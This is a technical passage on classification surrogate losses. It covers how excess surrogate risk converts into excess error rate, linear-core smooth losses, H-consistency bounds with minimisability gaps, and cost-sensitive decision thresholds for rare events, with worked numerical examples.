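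### What an excess of 0.01 allows

With base-2 logarithms, the lowest expected logistic loss at η is the entropy of the label, −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η). Subtracting this from φ(0) = 1 gives ψ for the logistic loss. All the losses in the table equal 1 at margin zero, which puts them on a common scale.

| Loss | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error rate when the excess surrogate risk is 0.01 | Excess surrogate risk that guarantees an excess error rate of at most 0.01 |
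|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, sigmoid | θ | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Squared, truncated squared | θ² | 0.100 | 0.0001 |
| Logistic (base 2) | ½[(1 + θ) log₂(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ)] | 0.118 | 0.00007 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.141 | 0.00005 |

An excess logistic risk of 0.01 allows an excess error rate of up to 0.118 with base-2 logarithms and 0.141 with natural logarithms, because 0.01 is a larger shortfall when measured in natural logarithms. Even the hinge loss's limit of 0.01 can be large when positives are rare. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a classifier that labels every payment legitimate has an excess error rate of at most 0.01.

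Bartlett and colleagues prove that no better bound of this kind exists. For every θ between 0 and 1, they construct a population and a function f with an excess error rate of exactly θ and an excess surrogate risk as close to ψ(θ) as we like. For example, with the squared loss, suppose every input has η = 0.55 and the model gives every input a score of zero, which counts as a negative prediction. The model is wrong 55% of the time, and the lowest possible error rate is 45%, so the excess error rate is 0.10. Its expected squared loss is 1, and the lowest possible value is 0.99, so the excess surrogate risk is 0.01, as in the table.

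The bound is the best possible only among those that hold for every population and use only the excess surrogate risk. If every input had η = 0.95 instead, each wrong decision would raise the expected squared loss at that input by at least 0.81. An excess surrogate risk of 0.01 would then allow wrong decisions on at most 1.2% of inputs, and the excess error rate would be at most 0.011.

### When close calls are rare

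The worst case for a curved loss occurs only when many inputs have η near 1/2. In 1999, Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced a low-noise condition that expresses how rare such inputs are. It requires that, for some constants c and β and every ε > 0, the share of inputs where η is within ε of 1/2 is at most c·ε^β. This share excludes inputs with η exactly 1/2, where both decisions are equally good. A larger β means fewer inputs have η near 1/2.

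Suppose that η is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which satisfies the condition with β = 1. For the squared loss, the excess error rate is largest for a given excess surrogate risk when the classifier is wrong wherever θ is below some cut-off t. The excess error rate is then t²/2 and the excess surrogate risk is t³/3. If the excess surrogate risk is 0.01, t is about 0.31 and the excess error rate is at most 0.048, about half the general bound. If the excess surrogate risk is 0.0001, the excess error rate is at most 0.0022, compared with a general bound of 0.01.

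The general result uses an equivalent form of the condition, which requires that the share of inputs on which a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier, again leaving out η = 1/2, is at most c·Δ^α. Here Δ is the classifier's excess error rate, α = β/(1 + β), and c may differ from the constant above. Bartlett and colleagues then split the wrong decisions at a cut-off t.

- Wrong decisions where θ is below t add at most t each, so together they add at most t·c·Δ^α to the excess error rate.
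- Wrong decisions where θ is at least t are expensive in surrogate loss. The ratio ψ(θ)/θ never falls as θ grows, so together they add at most t/ψ(t) times the excess surrogate risk.

With t = Δ^(1−α)/(2c), the first group accounts for at most half of Δ, and the second must account for the rest. For the squared loss, this gives

Δ ≤ (4c × excess surrogate risk)^(1/(2−α)).

The exponent is 1/2 when α = 0, which places no restriction on the population. It rises to 2/3 in the evenly spread example and to 1 when α = 1. However, the constants are loose. In the evenly spread example, c is √2, and the formula is tighter than the ordinary square-root bound only when the excess surrogate risk is below about 0.001.

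When α = 1, η stays at least some fixed distance from 1/2, except where it equals 1/2. For every calibrated loss, the bound on the excess error rate is then linear in the excess surrogate risk. For example, if η is never between 0.25 and 0.75 and the excess surrogate risk is 0.01, the excess error rate is at most 0.020 for the squared loss, 0.026 for the logistic and 0.037 for the exponential. The rate for the hinge loss does not improve, because its bound is already linear.

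A learner benefits from low noise without knowing α. But the low-noise condition describes η, which nobody observes, so relying on the better rate requires an assumption about the population.

### Why curvature leads to a square root

The squared, logistic and exponential losses all have a ψ that behaves like a multiple of θ² near zero. To see why, take an input with η = (1 + θ)/2 and a small score s. If φ is twice differentiable at zero, its expected loss is approximately

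C(s) ≈ φ(0) + θ·φ′(0)·s + ½φ″(0)·s².

The middle term pulls the score towards the right sign, but it is weak when θ is small. The last term, which comes from the curvature of φ, penalises any move away from zero. The best score is therefore proportional to θ, and so is the strength of the pull. Their product determines how much the loss falls:

ψ(θ) ≈ θ²·φ′(0)² / (2φ″(0)).

The coefficient of θ² is 1 for the squared loss, 0.72 for the base-2 logistic loss and 0.5 for the exponential loss, which explains their order in the table.

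Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, make this argument precise. They assume that φ is convex and twice continuously differentiable, with a negative slope and positive curvature at zero, and prove that ψ(θ) then lies between two positive multiples of θ² for all small θ. In the worst case, the excess error rate is therefore of the order of the square root of the excess surrogate risk. They prove the same rate for cross-entropy with any number of classes, so neural networks trained in the usual way have only a square-root guarantee.

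A loss that is linear around zero gives a linear bound. If φ has slope −a from margin −w to margin w, then C(s) falls at the constant rate aθ as the score rises from 0 to w, so ψ(θ) is at least a·w·θ. For the hinge loss, a and w are both 1. According to Mao and colleagues, Rafael Frongillo and Bo Waggoner proved in 2021 that every consistent loss that is convex and piecewise linear has a linear bound, and that a loss that is smooth and strongly curved near the decision boundary can have no better than a square-root bound.

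No loss can guarantee a faster than linear rate for every population. Since ψ is convex and starts at zero, it never rises above the straight line from zero to ψ(1). Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, note that a faster rate is possible if the loss may depend on the population, but the learner does not know the population.

### Smooth losses with a linear rate

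These results do not rule out a smooth loss with a linear conversion, although they seemed to. Smooth losses are easier to minimise, but Mehrdad Mahdavi and colleagues had found in 2014 that smoothing the hinge loss worsens its conversion rate. However, a smooth loss only needs a slope that changes gradually, so it can still be straight around zero, and the square-root theorem does not cover that case.

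Cao and colleagues construct such losses by first choosing the lowest expected loss H(η), then finding a loss that matches it. They set H(η) to the entropy of the label, which is the lowest expected cross-entropy, plus the lowest expected target loss, which is min(η, 1 − η) for two classes and the 0-1 loss. The ψ-transform of the new loss is then that of the logistic loss with natural logarithms, plus θ/2. The θ/2 term gives a linear bound, in which the excess error rate is at most twice the excess surrogate risk.

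The added term has a kink at η = 1/2, which becomes a straight stretch in the loss. Working out the two-class case gives, for a margin m equal to the true class's score minus the other's,

- ln(1 + e^(1−m)) when m is above 1,
- ln 2 + ½ − m/2 when m is between −1 and 1,
- 1 + ln(1 + e^(−1−m)) when m is below −1.

The slope is −½ throughout the middle piece and at both joins, so the loss has no corners. For η above 1/2, the best score difference is 1 + ln(η/(1 − η)), or about 1.85 at η = 0.7. This is one unit further from zero than for the ordinary logistic loss. Unlike with the hinge loss, η can therefore be recovered from the best score difference, although some researchers had conjectured that no loss could have both a linear bound and recoverable probabilities.

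The convolutional Fenchel–Young losses of Cao and colleagues work for any target loss with finitely many decisions. Their first bound multiplies the excess surrogate risk by the number of decisions, so it can be useless when there are many. They reduce this factor for targets with a simple structure, and a randomised decision rule reduces it to 1. Computing the loss requires solving a small minimisation problem for each case. For the 0-1 loss, sorting the scores solves this problem, and the decision is the class with the highest score.

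*Linear-Core Surrogates* constructs a loss more directly, by taking a straight line with slope −1 between margins −1 and 1 and attaching a smooth curve at each end. With logistic curves, the two-class loss is exactly twice that of Cao and colleagues, and a classifier's excess error rate is at most its excess surrogate risk. With more classes, the loss sums this function over the true class's margins against each of the others, and the constant in the bound is the same for any number of classes.

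Both constructions avoid the square-root theorem because it assumes positive curvature at the decision boundary, and their losses have none there. The introduction to *Linear-Core Surrogates* is confusing on this point because it attributes the logistic loss's slow conversion to "vanishing curvature", although the logistic loss has positive curvature at zero.

The main text of Cao and colleagues' paper contains proofs but no experiments. *Linear-Core Surrogates* includes several experiments, but only one concerns the conversion rate. That experiment considers inputs with η slightly above 1/2 and computes both kinds of excess risk exactly. On a logarithmic plot, the line for the new loss has slope 1 and the line for the logistic loss has slope 1/2. The experiment trains no model, so it illustrates the theorem without testing it on data.

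In the same calculation, if the straight stretch runs from −τ to τ, the bound on the excess error rate is the excess surrogate risk divided by τ, so a narrower stretch gives a weaker bound. At τ = 0.01, an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing. At τ = 0.00001, the computed curve coincides with the one for the logistic loss.

A second experiment trains an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20% to 60% of the training labels corrupted. Ambiguous images are the most likely to be mislabelled. With 30% of labels corrupted, the linear-core loss reaches 80.5% accuracy and cross-entropy reaches 77.8%. The linear-core loss leads by 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points across the noise levels, but the results have no error bars. The proposed explanation is that the slope of the loss is constant for all margins below 1, so badly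 mislabelled images cannot influence training more than others. The hinge loss has the same property, but the experiment doesn't include a hinge-type loss, so it cannot show whether smoothness contributes anything.

The paper also reports a 23-fold speed-up over a structured support vector machine in tagging the words of a sentence. The smooth loss lets the algorithm estimate gradients from a random sample of labels instead of considering every pair. This speed-up does not affect how surrogate risk converts into errors.

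### Is the hinge loss best?

The conversion table compares losses at the same excess surrogate risk, where the hinge loss seems better than the logistic and squared losses. But a smooth loss may reach a much lower excess with the same computing time or the same data.

*Linear-Core Surrogates* lists the standard optimisation rates for convex problems. After T steps, the loss is guaranteed to be within order 1/√T of its minimum if it has corners, and within order 1/T if it is smooth. Nesterov's accelerated method improves the rate for smooth losses to 1/T². Combining these rates with the conversions gives the following guarantees, with constants left out.

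| Loss and method | Excess surrogate risk after T steps | Excess error rate after T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, subgradient method | 1/√T | 1/√T |
| Logistic or squared, gradient descent | 1/T | 1/√T |
| Logistic or squared, accelerated | 1/T² | 1/T |
| Linear-core, gradient descent | 1/T | 1/T |
| Linear-core, accelerated | 1/T² | 1/T² |

With ordinary gradient descent, the faster optimisation of the logistic and squared losses exactly offsets their slower conversion. With acceleration, their guarantees become better than the hinge loss's, reaching 0.01 in about 100 steps instead of 10,000. These rates assume that each step uses the gradient over all the data. Large models usually train on small random batches, and the noise in those gradients can limit smooth losses to 1/√T as well. The square-root conversion would then weaken the guarantee for the logistic loss to T^(−1/4), which is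 worse than the hinge loss's 1/√T.

Estimation from a finite sample involves a similar trade-off. Bartlett and colleagues study a family of losses equal to a constant minus 2m plus |m|^p, where m is the margin. At p = 2 this is the squared loss, and as p grows it approaches twice the hinge loss for margins between −1 and 1. A larger p makes the loss less curved around zero, so a small excess surrogate risk allows less excess error. The excess error rate is of the order of the excess surrogate risk to the power (p − 1)/p. But a larger p also makes the guaranteed rate of estimation slower. For p of 2 or more and n training cases, the guarantee is that the excess surrogate risk due to sampling falls like n^(−p/(2(p−1))), which is 1/n for the squared loss and approaches 1/√n as p grows.

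The two exponents multiply to −1/2 for every p from 2 upwards. So if the model can represent the best function and nothing is known about the noise, the guarantee on the excess error rate is of order 1/√n for all these values of p. Below p = 2 the guarantee weakens as p falls, because the conversion from surrogate loss to error rate keeps getting worse while the estimation rate stays at 1/n.

Low noise favours curved losses. When η stays a fixed distance away from 1/2, the bound on excess error is proportional to the excess surrogate loss for all these losses, so the squared loss keeps the full benefit of its faster estimation. With 10,000 cases and constants left out, the bound is 0.0001 for the squared loss and close to 0.01 for very large p.

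Bartlett and colleagues checked the estimation rates in simulations with ten features and between 10 and 10,000 cases, repeating each setting 25 times. For p = 1.5 and p = 2, the excess surrogate risk fell at very nearly the predicted rate of 1/n once the samples were large enough. For p = 3.5, the results were noisier but compatible with the predicted n^(−0.7). The simulations used a single linear model class and an artificial population. The predicted rates are upper bounds, so the slower rate guaranteed for flat losses does not prove that the hinge loss needs more data in practice.

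## What if the model cannot represent the best classifier?

The guarantees so far assume that the learner can use any function. In a limited class, such as the linear functions, minimizing a calibrated loss can lead to far more errors than the best classifier in that class makes, even with the whole population to learn from. In such a class, improving the score at one input changes the scores at others, and minimizing the surrogate loss can produce a different trade-off between inputs than minimizing the 0-1 loss.

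### A small group far from zero

Suppose each case has a single feature x and the model's score is wx, with no intercept. Positive cases make up 90% of the total and all have x = 1, while the other 10% are negative and all have x = 20. Any w above 0 gives both groups a positive score and is wrong on 10% of cases, while any w below 0 is wrong on 90%.

The surrogate risk is 0.9φ(w) + 0.1φ(−20w). Its slope at w = 0 is

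0.9φ′(0) − 20 × 0.1φ′(0) = −1.1φ′(0).

A convex calibrated loss has a negative slope at zero, so this number is positive and the risk rises as w increases from 0. The risk is also convex in w, so every positive w has higher risk than w = 0, and the minimum is at a negative w. Minimizing any convex calibrated loss therefore gives w the sign that is wrong on 90% of cases, and more data makes this outcome more certain.

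The negative group has one-ninth as many cases as the positive group, but its scores move 20 times as fast when w changes. More generally, let a share p of cases be negative at x = D and the rest positive at x = 1. The slope at zero is then φ′(0)·(1 − p − pD), and the decision reverses when

pD > 1 − p.

D must be above 9 for a group of 10% and above 99 for a group of 1%. A value as large as 99 is more plausible when inputs are heavy-tailed. The reversal raises the error rate from p to 1 − p, and this increase is larger when the distant group is rarer.

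An intercept solves the problem if it can be large enough. The score (21 − 2x)/19 is +1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 20, so its hinge loss is zero. If the intercept can be at most 0.02 in size, the score 0.02 − 0.002x still classifies every case correctly, but minimizing the hinge loss gives 0.02 − 0.051x, which is negative at x = 1 and wrong on 90% of cases. Minimizing a surrogate loss can therefore fail to find a perfect classifier even when the model class contains one.

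Non-convex losses can avoid the reversal, at least in principle. With the original score wx, the risk for the sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(m) approaches its lowest value, 0.2, as w grows, and the decisions for positive w are wrong on only 10% of cases. But the slope of the risk at w = 0 is also positive, so gradient descent with small steps, starting from zero, moves to a negative w and stops at a local minimum with a risk of about 0.97.

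### Label noise and boosting

Boosting combines many weak rules into a weighted sum, so it too works with a limited class. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) study a broad family of boosting algorithms that minimise a convex function of the margins, including AdaBoost. They assume random classification noise, which flips each label with the same probability. They prove that for every such algorithm and every noise rate above zero, there is a simple data set that the algorithm learns efficiently without noise but cannot learn to an accuracy above 1/2 when the labels are noisy. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the total size of the weights helps.

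A small example shows how a little noise can do this. Two weak rules output x₁ and x₂, the score is a·x₁ + b·x₂, and every case is truly positive.

| Share of cases | x₁ | x₂ | Score after training with 10% label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 1/4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.16 |

The score x₁ alone is positive everywhere. Without noise, minimizing the logistic loss also gives scores that are positive everywhere, because making them larger keeps reducing the loss. With 10% of labels flipped, the best logistic score at any single input is ln 9, about 2.2, and much higher scores increase the loss substantially. The first group therefore keeps a near 2.3, which adds only about 0.02 to the scores of the other two groups.

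Only changing b can increase those groups' scores. Raising b increases the second group's score five times as fast as it lowers the third group's, and the third group is only twice as large. So b grows to about 19, and the model misclassifies half of all cases.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the failure comes from the linear model class, not from the losses or the algorithms. The example supports them in part, because the failure needs both the limited class and the convex loss. Each input has η = 0.9, so a learner free to choose any function would give every input the score ln 9 and decide correctly everywhere. But minimising the 0-1 loss over the same linear class, with the same noisy labels, would also give the right decisions.

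### What the hinge loss can still guarantee

Some guarantees still hold when the class is limited. Suppose some function in the class has a margin of at least 1 on all but a share μ of cases, and a margin of at least −L on the rest. Its hinge risk is then at most μ(1 + L), so the minimum hinge risk in the class is too. Because the hinge loss is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, the minimiser's error rate is also at most μ(1 + L).

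In the reversal example, w = 1 gives μ = 0.1 and L = 20, so the bound is 2.1, which is too large to be informative. If the negative group were at x = 2 instead, the bound would be 0.3, and minimizing the hinge loss would give the right sign.

The factor 1 + L is the hinge loss at margin −L, where the squared loss is (1 + L)² and the exponential loss is e^L. Every convex calibrated loss grows at least linearly as the margin falls, which may explain why the hinge loss does well by this measure. Zhong reports that Shai Ben-David and colleagues argued in 2012 that the hinge loss is optimal among convex losses for margin-based guarantees of this general kind with linear predictors. Their claim concerns worst-case guarantees, and the hinge loss still fails in the reversal example, along with all the others.

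### When an inconsistent loss does better

If consistency over all functions doesn't ensure good decisions within a limited set of models, an inconsistent loss may do better there. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, found a case where one did, with ten classes and 100 features. They drew the inputs uniformly from a ball and labelled each one with the class whose linear score was highest, so a linear model could classify every input correctly. The true weights for the ten classes depended on only two underlying directions, which made several classes similar.

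In one experiment, linear models were trained on 10,000 cases using either the Crammer–Singer loss, which is not consistent for three or more classes, or the sum of a separate logistic loss for each class, which is consistent. Over five repetitions, the average test accuracy was 94.4% for Crammer–Singer and 87.5% for the logistic loss. In one repetition, the accuracies were 94.2% and 82.6%.

Long and Servedio attribute this to how each loss treats the scores of similar classes. When classes are similar, a good linear model gives the right class a high score and its neighbours scores nearly as high. The Crammer–Singer loss is zero as long as the right class leads by at least 1. The separate logistic losses still penalise the neighbours' high scores, because each is used to fit the probability of its own class, and a linear model cannot fit those probabilities well here.

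A loss is *H-consistent* if, for every population, driving the surrogate risk to its minimum within the class H also drives the error rate to its minimum within H. A weaker property, *realisable H-consistency*, requires this only for populations on which some function in H makes no errors. The reversal example shows that no convex calibrated loss is H-consistent for scores of the form wx.

Long and Servedio prove that the Crammer–Singer loss is realisable H-consistent for any class closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying a function in the class by a constant gives another function in the class.

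1. Take functions in H that make no errors. The right class always leads, so the loss is never above 1.
2. Multiply all scores by a large constant. The lead exceeds 1 on almost all inputs, where the loss becomes zero. The lowest surrogate risk in H is therefore zero.
3. The loss is at least 1 whenever the decision is wrong, so a function with a surrogate risk of ε has an error rate of at most ε.

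The theorem also covers deep networks if nothing limits the size of their outputs. It does not cover the class with the small intercept, because scaling up a perfect classifier would push the intercept past its limit of 0.02.

Long and Servedio construct a population on which the separate logistic losses fail. Eight points lie at equal distances around a circle, and each is its own class. Four classes have a probability of 20% each, and the four between them have 5% each. A linear model can classify all eight correctly, but the one that minimises the logistic losses gets at least 20% of cases wrong.

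The same construction works with a squared version of the loss, which makes the scores easy to compute. At a point from a rare class, the right class scores 0.1 and each of the two neighbouring common classes scores 0.28, so the model gets every case from the four rare classes wrong. In the reversal example the fit favoured the small group because it was far away, but here all points are equally far from the centre and the fit favours the common classes.

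The result does not extend to cross-entropy, which depends on the differences between scores. If the right class has the highest score on every input, scaling the scores up drives cross-entropy to zero, whereas a wrong decision always gives a loss of at least ln 2. The three-step argument therefore works for cross-entropy as well.

Changing the class of scoring functions can also help. Zhang and Agarwal (2020), in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, show that separate logistic or hinge losses can recover the best linear classifier in the realisable case if training uses a more suitable class, which Zhong describes as a larger class of piecewise linear functions.

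### Bounds for a particular class

Realisable H-consistency says nothing about populations on which every function in the class makes some errors, or about training that stops short of the minimum. In 2022, Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong introduced *H-consistency bounds* to cover both. Write R(H) for the lowest error rate in the class and R_φ(H) for the lowest surrogate risk. The bounds have the form

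R(f) − R(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ(R_φ(f) − R_φ(H) + M_φ(H))

for every f in H and every population, where Γ is a concave function that never decreases. The two extra terms, M(H) and M_φ(H), are the *minimisability gaps* of the 0-1 loss and the surrogate. For the surrogate,

M_φ(H) = R_φ(H) − the average over x of the lowest expected loss that H can reach at x.

The first term requires a single function for all inputs, while the second allows a different function at each input. The gap is the extra loss from having to use a single function, and it is never negative.

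In the reversal example, the hinge loss is zero at x = 1 when w = 1 and zero at x = 20 when w = −0.05, so the second term is zero. The model must use the same w for both groups, however, and for w between −0.05 and 1 the hinge risk is 1 + 1.1w. The best choice is w = −0.05, with a risk of 0.945, so the gap is 0.945. For the 0-1 loss, the gap is 0.1.

For the hinge loss and this class, Γ(t) = t. At the hinge minimiser, the bound reads

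0.9 − 0.1 + 0.1 ≤ 0 + 0.945.

So it holds, and it permits an error rate of up to 94.5%. The other convex losses do no better.

| Loss | Best w | Minimisability gap | Error rate the bound permits | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | −0.050 | 0.945 | 94.5% | 90% |
| Squared | −0.027 | 0.970 | 98.5% | 90% |
| Logistic (base 2) | −0.060 | 0.978 | 99.6% | 90% |
| Exponential | −0.038 | 0.982 | almost 100% | 90% |
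| Sigmoid | grows without limit | 0.2 | 20% | 10% |

The example also shows why the bound must include the gaps. Without them, and with Γ(0) = 0, the bound would imply that the hinge minimiser is as accurate as the best function in the class, but it is actually 80 percentage points worse.

### When the gap is zero

Mao and colleagues show that the gap is at most the approximation error of the same loss. The gap is therefore zero whenever H contains a function that minimises the surrogate risk over all functions, or functions whose risk comes arbitrarily close to the infimum. It is also zero when H contains every measurable function, provided that the loss at an input depends only on the score at that input.

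This proviso excludes the adversarial 0-1 loss, which counts a decision as wrong if a small change to the input could make it wrong. If two neighbouring inputs have opposite labels, a function can avoid this loss at either one but not at both. Zhong notes that the gap for this loss is generally positive even when the learner can use any function.

Mao and colleagues also say that the gap vanishes in realisable cases, which they consider especially relevant to complex neural networks. "Realisable" has to refer to the surrogate here, because the class with the small intercept contains a classifier that makes no errors but still has a gap of 0.928 for the hinge loss. When labels are noisy, the approximation error of a network trained with the logistic loss vanishes only if the network can represent the log-odds ln(η/(1 − η)) at almost every input. Fitting the training labels perfectly does not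 show that it can, because the gap concerns the whole population.

### What the bounds add for linear models and networks

A class is *complete* if, at every input, its functions can produce any real number as a score. The functions wx do this at x = 1 and x = 20. For a complete class, the lowest expected loss at each input is the same as with unrestricted functions. The gap then equals the approximation error, and the H-consistency bound reduces to the excess-risk bound given by the ψ-transform. H-consistency bounds, which Mao and colleagues present as tighter than excess-risk bounds, have this advantage only when the class limits the scores.

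When the class limits the scores a model can give, the excess-risk bound can be much looser than the H-consistency bound. Suppose each input determines its label, the scores at each input range from −0.5 to 0.5, and some function in the class scores 0.5 in the right direction everywhere. This function makes no errors, but its hinge risk is 0.5, so the excess-risk bound guarantees only that its error rate is at most 50%. The H-consistency bound subtracts the 0.5 that no function in the class could avoid and correctly gives an error rate of zero.

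Zhong works out the bounds for linear functions w·x + b with inputs of length at most 1, weights of limited size and an intercept between −B and B. Each bound has the form

T(R(f) − R(H) + M(H)) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ(H) + M_φ(H),

where T plays the role of the ψ-transform.

| Loss | T(t) for small t | Holds up to t = | T(t) beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | min(B, 1)·t | 1 | – |
| Sigmoid, steepness k | tanh(kB)·t | 1 | – |
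| Truncated squared | t² | B | 2Bt − B² |
| Logistic (base 2) | ½[(1 + t) log₂(1 + t) + (1 − t) log₂(1 − t)] | tanh(B/2) | 1 − ½(1 + t) log₂(1 + e^(−B)) − ½(1 − t) log₂(1 + e^B) |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − t²) | tanh(B) | 1 − ½(1 + t)e^(−B) − ½(1 − t)e^B |

The worst input is x = 0, where the weights have no effect, so the limit on the weights doesn't appear. The score there can only range from −B to B. The cut-off in the third column is the value of t at which the best unrestricted score reaches B. For larger t, the best score the model can give is B, and T becomes a straight line.

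The same table applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The only change is that ΛB replaces B, where Λ limits the total size of the output weights and B now limits the intercept inside the hidden units. At x = 0, such a network can produce scores from −ΛB to ΛB.

A small B can change the ranking of the losses. With B = 0.1 and a right-hand side of 0.05, the hinge bound is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, while the squared bound is 0.3. Without the limit on the scores, the bounds would be 0.05 for the hinge loss and 0.22 for the squared loss. The ranking changes partly because the squared loss is twice as steep as the hinge loss at zero.

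Zhong proves that T cannot be improved without assumptions about the population, but the bound can still be useless. To apply it to the class with the small intercept, we divide the inputs by 20 so that their length is at most 1, which only rescales w. Then B = 0.02, and the hinge bound on the error rate is 0.928/0.02, or about 46, although no error rate can exceed 1.

### A refinement that depends on the classifier

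The basic bounds use the same conversion at every input and for every function in the class. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, allow the conversion to include factors that vary with both. The result has the same form as before, except that the right-hand side becomes

Γ(γ(f) × [R_φ(f) − R_φ(H) + M_φ(H)]),

where γ(f) combines the factors over all inputs. Setting every factor to 1 gives the earlier bound.

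The squared loss shows what this can achieve. Let s be the share of inputs at which f disagrees with the Bayes classifier. For a complete class, one choice of factors gives

excess error rate ≤ √(s × excess surrogate risk).

The earlier bound had no s, so the new one is tighter whenever f disagrees with the Bayes classifier on only part of the population. The low-noise condition limits s to c·Δ^α, where Δ is the excess error rate. Substituting this gives

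Δ ≤ (c × excess surrogate risk)^(1/(2−α)),

without the factor of 4 in the bound from the earlier cut-off argument. When η is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the excess surrogate risk is 0.01, the new formula allows an excess error rate of 0.058. The old formula allowed 0.147, and the true maximum is 0.048.

The refinement improves the conversion but does not remove the minimisability gap. In the reversal example, it lowers the error rate permitted for the squared loss from 98.5% to 97%.

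### An unknown quantity in the bound

Zhong describes the gap as something "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". Calculating it requires knowing the lowest expected loss at each input, which depends on η, and the best function in the class. This is a serious practical objection because if a bound contains an unknown term that can be close to 1, a low excess surrogate risk within the class does not guarantee a low error rate.

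Mao and colleagues answer that such a term is unavoidable. They start with a bound that holds, with the same concave Γ, for every population consisting of a single input. They then average over inputs and apply Jensen's inequality to get a bound for mixed populations. The averaging introduces the gap M_φ(H), because the average shortfall from the best loss at each input is exactly R_φ(f) − R_φ(H) + M_φ(H). They add that the gap is never larger than the approximation error, which is also unknown, for the same reason.

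Mao and colleagues also use the gap to compare losses. They consider a family that includes cross-entropy and losses that limit the penalty for badly misclassified cases. Moving from cross-entropy towards the more limited penalties reduces the gap, but the bound then grows with the number of classes. For a loss halfway between cross-entropy and the mean absolute error, the conversion with 1,000 classes is 5.6 times as large as for cross-entropy. They therefore favour cross-entropy when the gaps are small and suggest that this partly explains its popularity. The comparison can guide the choice of a loss, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for a particular model.

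A user can still put a rough upper limit on the gap. Surrogate losses are not negative, so the gap is at most R_φ(H), which is at most the surrogate risk of any model in the class. A user can estimate that risk on fresh cases. In the reversal example, the hinge risk is 0.945, barely below the 1 that a score of zero would give, which is a sign that something is wrong.

A hinge risk of 0.945 does not by itself identify the cause. If every input had η = 0.5275, the lowest possible hinge risk would also be 0.945, and a model that could output a constant score of 1 would have no gap. The best possible error rate would then be 47%, and no larger class could improve on it. Counting errors on fresh cases distinguishes the two situations here. In the reversal example, it would show a 90% error rate, which changing the sign of w would reduce to 10%.

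## Which decisions are right when the costly class is rare?

The guarantees so far concern the error rate, which weights missed failures and false alarms equally. When failures are rare, the classifier with the lowest error rate often raises no alarms, and minimizing a consistent surrogate loss leads to that classifier. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the right decision is to raise an alarm when η(x) is above a threshold lower than 1/2, and either the loss or the cut-off on the score has to change to match that threshold.

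### A million inputs and 100 failures

Suppose a monitoring system checks a million inputs and 100 of them lead to a failure, so the base rate p is 0.0001. A positive label means a failure, and a positive decision means an alarm. A thousand of the inputs look risky. Each of these has η = 0.05, so together they account for 50 failures. The other 50 failures are spread evenly over the remaining 999,000 inputs, where η is about 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The last column of the table assumes that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

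| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Errors | Cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Flag the 1,000 risky inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 50,950 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 999,900 | 999,900 | 999,900 |

No input has η above 1/2, so the Bayes classifier for the 0-1 loss never flags one. It is right 99.99% of the time but misses every rare event. Flagging the risky inputs produces ten times as many errors but roughly halves the cost.

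Minimising the usual surrogates leads to the same useless rule of never raising an alarm. The best logistic score is ln(0.05/0.95), about −2.9, for the risky inputs and about −9.9 for the others. The best hinge score is −1 for both. All these scores are negative, as calibration guarantees. More data, a larger hypothesis class or a better optimiser would only bring the model closer to this rule.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, describes how C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, often prunes a tree to a single node when all classes but one are rare. The pruned tree assigns every case to the common class, so it is useless if missing a rare case is a serious error.

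### The threshold that the costs imply

Let a be the extra cost of raising an alarm when there is no failure, and m the extra cost of staying silent when there is one. At an input with failure probability η, an alarm has an expected extra cost of (1 − η)a and silence has one of ηm. An alarm is therefore the better choice when ηm exceeds (1 − η)a, which means that η is above

c = a/(a + m).

The cost-sensitive threshold is 1/2 when the two errors cost the same and 1/1,001, or about 0.001, when a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms. The risky inputs have event probabilities far above 0.001, and the others have probabilities far below it.

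In this example, flagging the risky inputs raises 19 false alarms for every failure caught, while flagging the others would raise 19,979. Flagging only the risky inputs is best whenever a miss costs between 19 and 19,979 times as much as a false alarm. When the risks are this far apart, a rough idea of the costs can be enough.

Elkan starts from a table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and outcome, and shows that the decisions depend only on a single number derived from it, the threshold. Some mistakes in the table therefore don't change the decisions. He criticises the cost table of a well-known credit data set, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults and 1 to refusing a good customer. A refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the customer is, so the table gives wrong totals when we compare different groups of customers. But in cash terms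 a good loan gains 1 and a bad one loses 5, so the bank should refuse when the risk of default is above 1/6, which is the same threshold that the table gives.

Costs can also vary between inputs. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment of x dollars gains the bank $20, refusing an honest one loses $20, approving a fraudulent one loses x, and approving an honest one gains 2% of x. The threshold for refusal is then

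(20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x),

which is 40% for a payment of $10, 15% for $100 and 3.8% for $1,000. The bank should refuse some large payments that are probably honest. As x grows, the threshold approaches 2% and never falls below it, because the profit on honest payments grows along with the possible loss.

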